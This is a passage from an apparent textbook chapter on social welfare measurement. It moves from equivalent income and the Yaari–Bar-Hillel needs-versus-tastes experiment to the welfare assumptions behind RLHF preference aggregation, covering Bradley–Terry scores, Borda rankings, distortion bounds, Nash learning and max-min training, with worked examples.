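Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised a different objection to money-metric utility in 1988, and it applies to equivalent income too. Suppose we move £1,000 from Cal to Ben, who is poorer and less healthy. Because Ben now has more money, he would pay more to be cured, £2,800, so his equivalent income rises by only £200, to £20,200. Cal's falls to £24,000. The sum and the product of their equivalent incomes both fall, so a rule that gives limited priority to the worse off may reject the transfer, while leximin approves it.

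Blackorby and Donaldson concluded from this result that money-metric utility is a flawed basis for judging social welfare, while Fleurbaey and Maniquet took it as an argument for leximin. Adler and Decancq report that Kristof Bosmans and colleagues replied in 2018 that we shouldn't insist on every transfer from richer to poorer, since the recipient may value the goods much less than the giver does. That seems the better response for anyone who finds absolute priority for the worst off too extreme.

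### Whether needs and tastes call for different rules

Equivalent income depends on the strength of Ana's preference for health but not on the source of that preference. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) reports an experiment that suggests many people think the source matters. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people in Israel and elsewhere how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith.

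In one version, the two men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 from each grapefruit or avocado. If Jones receives 8 grapefruit and Smith receives everything else, each man gets 800 milligrams. If Jones receives all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, they get 1,200 and 600 milligrams, the highest possible total.

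In another version, the same numbers describe tastes. Jones and Smith have similar incomes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Different groups saw each version, and some groups saw a lower number for Smith.

| What the numbers describe | Smith's number for each fruit | Respondents | Equalised the numbers | Maximised the total |
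|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Vitamins | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Vitamins | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |

When Smith absorbed vitamins less well, most people gave him more fruit to make up for it, at least until Jones would have had to give up a great deal. At 9.1 milligrams, equality would leave Jones with only 2 grapefruit, and most respondents gave Jones more. When Smith merely liked the fruit less, few people compensated him.

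A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two versions alike, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider this a major shortcoming of all the rules they tested. A welfarist can reply that the numbers measure different things in the two versions. Milligrams of a vitamin may be a fair measure of how well the fruit serves each man, while the price someone will pay is weak evidence of how well off he is. The answers would then show that people reject willingness to pay as a measure of welfare, not that they want separate rules for needs and tastes.

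Labelling each case as need or taste wouldn't settle the matter either, because most cases mix the two. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires expensive materials. We could call this requirement a need, a taste or a condition of being productive. Ana's £12,000 is also ambiguous, because she may be in more pain than Ben or may mind the same pain more. Her equivalent income is £18,000 in either case.

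## What the feedback used to train AI systems reveals about welfare

Developers of language models also have to combine many people's preferences, and much of their evidence is people's choices between two answers. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They show people two of its answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model that gives every answer a score. They then adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, while keeping its behaviour close to the original.

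The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers have scores s and t, the model sets the probability that someone chooses the first at

1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t))).

The probability of choosing an answer over another is 50 per cent if their scores are equal, 73 per cent if its score is 1 higher, and 88 per cent if its score is 2 higher. Suppose three answers give Ana and Ben the welfare numbers x = (1, 12), y = (3, 8) and z = (4, 4), and each person chooses according to the model, with their own welfare numbers as scores. Ana picks y over x 88 per cent of the time, and Ben picks x over y 98 per cent of the time.

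### Why pooled scores follow the Borda count

Developers normally fit a single set of scores to everyone's choices between answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that these scores rank answers by their Borda count, which here is how often an answer wins, on average, against the others. This holds if each answer can have any score and we know how often people choose each answer over every other.

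If an answer wins more or less often than its score predicts, adjusting the score improves the fit. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

The table shows the win rates if Ana and Ben each make half the choices.

| Answer | Against x | Against y | Against z | Average |
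|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 55.1% | 52.4% | 53.71% |
| y | 44.9% | – | 62.5% | 53.74% |
| z | 47.6% | 37.5% | – | 42.55% |

The pooled scores put y narrowly first, although x has the highest total welfare and beats both other answers head to head. Ben loses twice as much going from x to z as from y to z, but his choices barely reflect this because he already rejects z 98 per cent of the time when the alternative is y. The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. If we add a reworded copy of y, x moves ahead of y, by 54.2 to 52.5 per cent.

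Real scoring models are less flexible than the theorem assumes, since they have to score answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues report that a model restricted in this way can give an answer a higher score than one that everyone prefers to it. This problem adds to Borda's defects as a welfare rule, which we saw in the cake example.

### Gains without levels

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that if we watched each person choose many times, instead of pooling everyone's choices, we could recover each person's utilities apart from an added constant. The constant can't be recovered because Ana picks y over x 88 per cent of the time whether her utilities for y and x are 3 and 1 or 1,003 and 1,001.

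The missing constant can make recovered scores misleading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which keeping an engine is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage. A common training method recovers scores of 0.24 and 0.30, which get the gap between keeping and replacing the engine exactly right at each mileage but reverse the order of the two original values. Scores recovered separately for Ana and Ben could reverse the order of their welfare levels in the same way.

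Comparing Ana's and Ben's gains also requires assuming that the same number, β, multiplies everyone's differences in utility before the formula turns them into probabilities. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. A higher β means less noise in people's choices. If Ana's β were half of Ben's, because she was tired or careless, her 88 per cent would reflect a gain of 4 on his scale instead of 2. We can't tell from her choices alone which gain is correct.

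We can classify the information using the invariance conditions from earlier, assuming we have many choices from each person and a record of who made each choice.

| Noise in people's choices | Rewriting that fits the same choices | Rules the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | aᵢ + buᵢ | The sum, or sums with a fixed weight for each person |
| Different for each person, by an unknown amount | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | Only dictatorships, unless we drop binary independence |
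| None | φᵢ(uᵢ) | Only dictatorships, unless we drop binary independence |

The last column is inferred from the model, given weak Pareto and a single ordering of welfare lists, not from observations of how people choose. Even in the first row, the data don't support leximin, which needs comparable welfare levels, or the Nash product, which needs a zero point for each person. Equal noise is also a convention, much like the equal scales of relative utilitarianism. It makes people's gains comparable by assuming that people who choose equally consistently have equally much at stake.

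### How much welfare can be lost

Much of the theory considers a harder case, in which each person makes only one comparison. Then even equal noise isn't enough to find the answer with the highest total. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70 per cent of people gain 1 from a new answer and the rest lose M. The first group chooses the new answer 73 per cent of the time. Those choices alone make up 51 per cent of all choices, so the new answer wins even if M is a million. *The Sign Estimator* also shows that, under certain conditions, pooled fitting gives people less weight the more decisive their choices are.

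The proposed remedy is to fit only which answer wins each comparison overall and ignore the margin. This ranks answers by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric. With two equally weighted people they always are, so in our example the majority's order of x, y, z matches the totals of 13, 11 and 8. The remedy fails in the 70–30 example, where the differences are not symmetric.

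No method can avoid such failures entirely, because different welfare profiles can produce the same choices. Let utilities run from 0 to 1 and set β at 5. Suppose 19.9 per cent of people get 1 from a special answer and 0 from any other, while everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Every answer, including the special one, then wins half its comparisons. The data would be the same if everyone were indifferent, or if a different answer were special. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080.

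Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the highest average utility available divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
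|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become more reliable, because noise in those choices is the only evidence of how strongly people feel. Someone who always picks the better answer picks it just as often when the difference is trivial as when it is large.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. If Arrow's three voters choose between disarmament, cold war and hot war, it gives each option a probability of one third. The method is named after Nash equilibrium, which is also used to define the price of anarchy, and it doesn't use the Nash product. In our example, the method always gives x, because x beats both other answers, whereas the Nash product is highest for y.

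The guarantee follows from two facts. First, the lottery with the highest average utility, W*, can't beat the Nash lottery, whose average utility is W. Second, when a person compares answers worth u and v, the chance of choosing the first exceeds one half by at most β(u/4 − kv), where k = (p − ½)/β and p is the chance in the table's middle column. Applying this to the Nash lottery against the best one and averaging over people gives W/4 − kW* ≥ 0. So W*/W is at most 1/(4k), which equals the bound.

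Pooled scoring does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large, which is twice the minimum. The distortion can grow exponentially with β if the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. For example, if the original model almost never gives the answer that most people like best, training has to choose between the remaining answers, whose scores depend mostly on comparisons with the one it can't use.

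These ratios depend on where zero utility is set, which the choices don't show. If we added 1 to everyone's utility in the example above, the averages would be 1.199 and 1.080, and the ratio would fall from 2.48 to 1.11, though the data would be the same. Using a range from 0 to 1 sets the zero by assumption, and the Nash product needs the same kind of assumption.

A good average can also hide poor results for some groups. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the model answer different groups differently. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. They used the ratings as a direct measure of welfare, which assumes that people use the rating scale in the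 same way.

### Max-min training and the missing zero

Rules that favour the worse off need more information than this. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but the Nash product favours the first. One comparison per person can't reveal the difference, since a population evenly split between strong opposing preferences chooses each answer as often as an indifferent population does. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about utilities, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people, and that we could then apply any welfare function. But those assumptions include the utility levels, because a model that calculates utility from an answer's features, with no added constant for each person, fixes everyone's zero in advance.

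Max-min training, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to build an egalitarian rule into the process. Like maximin, it needs level comparability. Choices don't provide this, so max-min training has to rely on a convention about where to set each person's zero. The table applies max-min to Ana and Ben under three conventions, all of which fit the same choices.

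| Each person's zero | x | y | z | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original zero | (1, 12) | (3, 8) | (4, 4) | z |
| Their worst answer | (0, 8) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | y |
| Their best answer | (−3, 0) | (−1, −4) | (0, −8) | x |

The second row protects whoever has gained least compared with their worst answer, and the third protects whoever has given up most compared with their best. Either may be a reasonable way to divide concessions, but neither identifies who is badly off.

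*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a product rule to a user and a model rather than to several people. The developers train the model to maximise the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's own "welfare". They define both scales. For instance, half of the user's score depends on the quality of the answer and half on how short and quick it is. By defining the scales, they also stipulate the zero that a product rule needs.

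### Avoiding a common scale

Policy aggregation, another proposal from 2024, is designed to avoid comparing reward scales. A policy is a complete rule for how the system behaves. Baccelli's argument suggests that if such a method respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, it must compare something else. This could be the share of all possible policies that each person likes less than a given one.

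Suppose the possible policies are all the ways of choosing at random between x, y and z. Ana likes two-thirds of them less than always giving y, and Ben likes half of them less. The shares add up to 7/6 for y and to 1 for each of x and z, so y wins. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 10 doesn't change her share, so the comparison is meaningful even if each person's noise is different. But the shares measure positions among the available policies, not welfare. As with relative utilitarianism, whose totals are the same in this case, adding a terrible policy that nobody wants could change the winner.

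### The impact-space method

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. They describe each option by its features, such as how long a patient has waited for a kidney, and estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature. They then measure a person's welfare under an AI system by how much better its decisions are, in that person's view, than coin tosses.

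This supplies both missing comparisons. Equal noise gives people's gains a common unit, and the coin toss gives everyone's welfare a zero point. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize the effect of all the system's decisions as a list of numbers, one for each feature, which they call the system's impact. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers, so finding the highest total welfare, with or without a minimum for each person, is a standard linear programming problem.

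Suppose a system faces two questions equally often, whether to give x or y and whether to give x or z. On the first question, choosing x lowers Ana's welfare by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, compared with a coin toss. On the second, it lowers Ana's by 1.5 and raises Ben's by 4. Choosing y or z instead has the opposite effect.

| Aim | First question | Second question | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
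|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always x | Always x | −2.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Highest total with nobody below zero | Always y | x 83% of the time | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Highest possible minimum | Always y | x 77% of the time | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

In the second row, Ana gets her way on the question where Ben loses least relative to what she gains. A minimum works like an extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Here, we could get the same result by adding up welfare with a weight of 2.67 for Ana.

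The three aims differ in the comparisons they require. Maximizing the total requires gains to be comparable between people. The minimum of zero doesn't compare people, because each person only has to do at least as well as under their own coin toss, and rescaling one person's numbers can't change whether they do. The last aim compares gains over the coin toss as if they were levels of welfare. It treats Ana and Ben as equally well off under the coin toss, although on the original scale Ana's average welfare would then be 2.25 and Ben's would be 9.

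Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of real choices. In one, where 2,387 people compared answers from language models, maximising total welfare left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Setting a minimum for each person prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because of a small number of people whose minimum was hard to meet.

The other data included several hundred comparisons of kidney patients from each person, and choices between recipients of donated food made by 19 people involved in a food charity. In both cases, people disagreed more about how much each feature mattered than about which features counted in an option's favour. A system that in effect follows one person picked at random therefore lost only a limited share of the highest possible total.

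This finding depends on everyone's choices being equally noisy. The method infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so someone who answers carefully appears to care more than someone who answers in a hurry. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked whether more complicated utility functions would change the results. For kidneys, these functions predicted 89.1 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 87.8 per cent for the simpler ones, but using the simpler functions reduced welfare by only about 1 per cent. The check tested the shape of each person's utility function, not whether one person's unit equals another's. People also have a reason to exaggerate, because more consistent answers have more influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under pooled training, a person whose choices are noisy can gain by answering as if their preferences were stronger than they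 are.

In the kidney data, respondents judged which of two patients should get a kidney, and each respondent's utility measures how closely the system's decisions match those judgements. A rule that raises the lowest of these utilities therefore protects the respondent who disagrees most with the system, and it may not benefit the worst-off patient at all.
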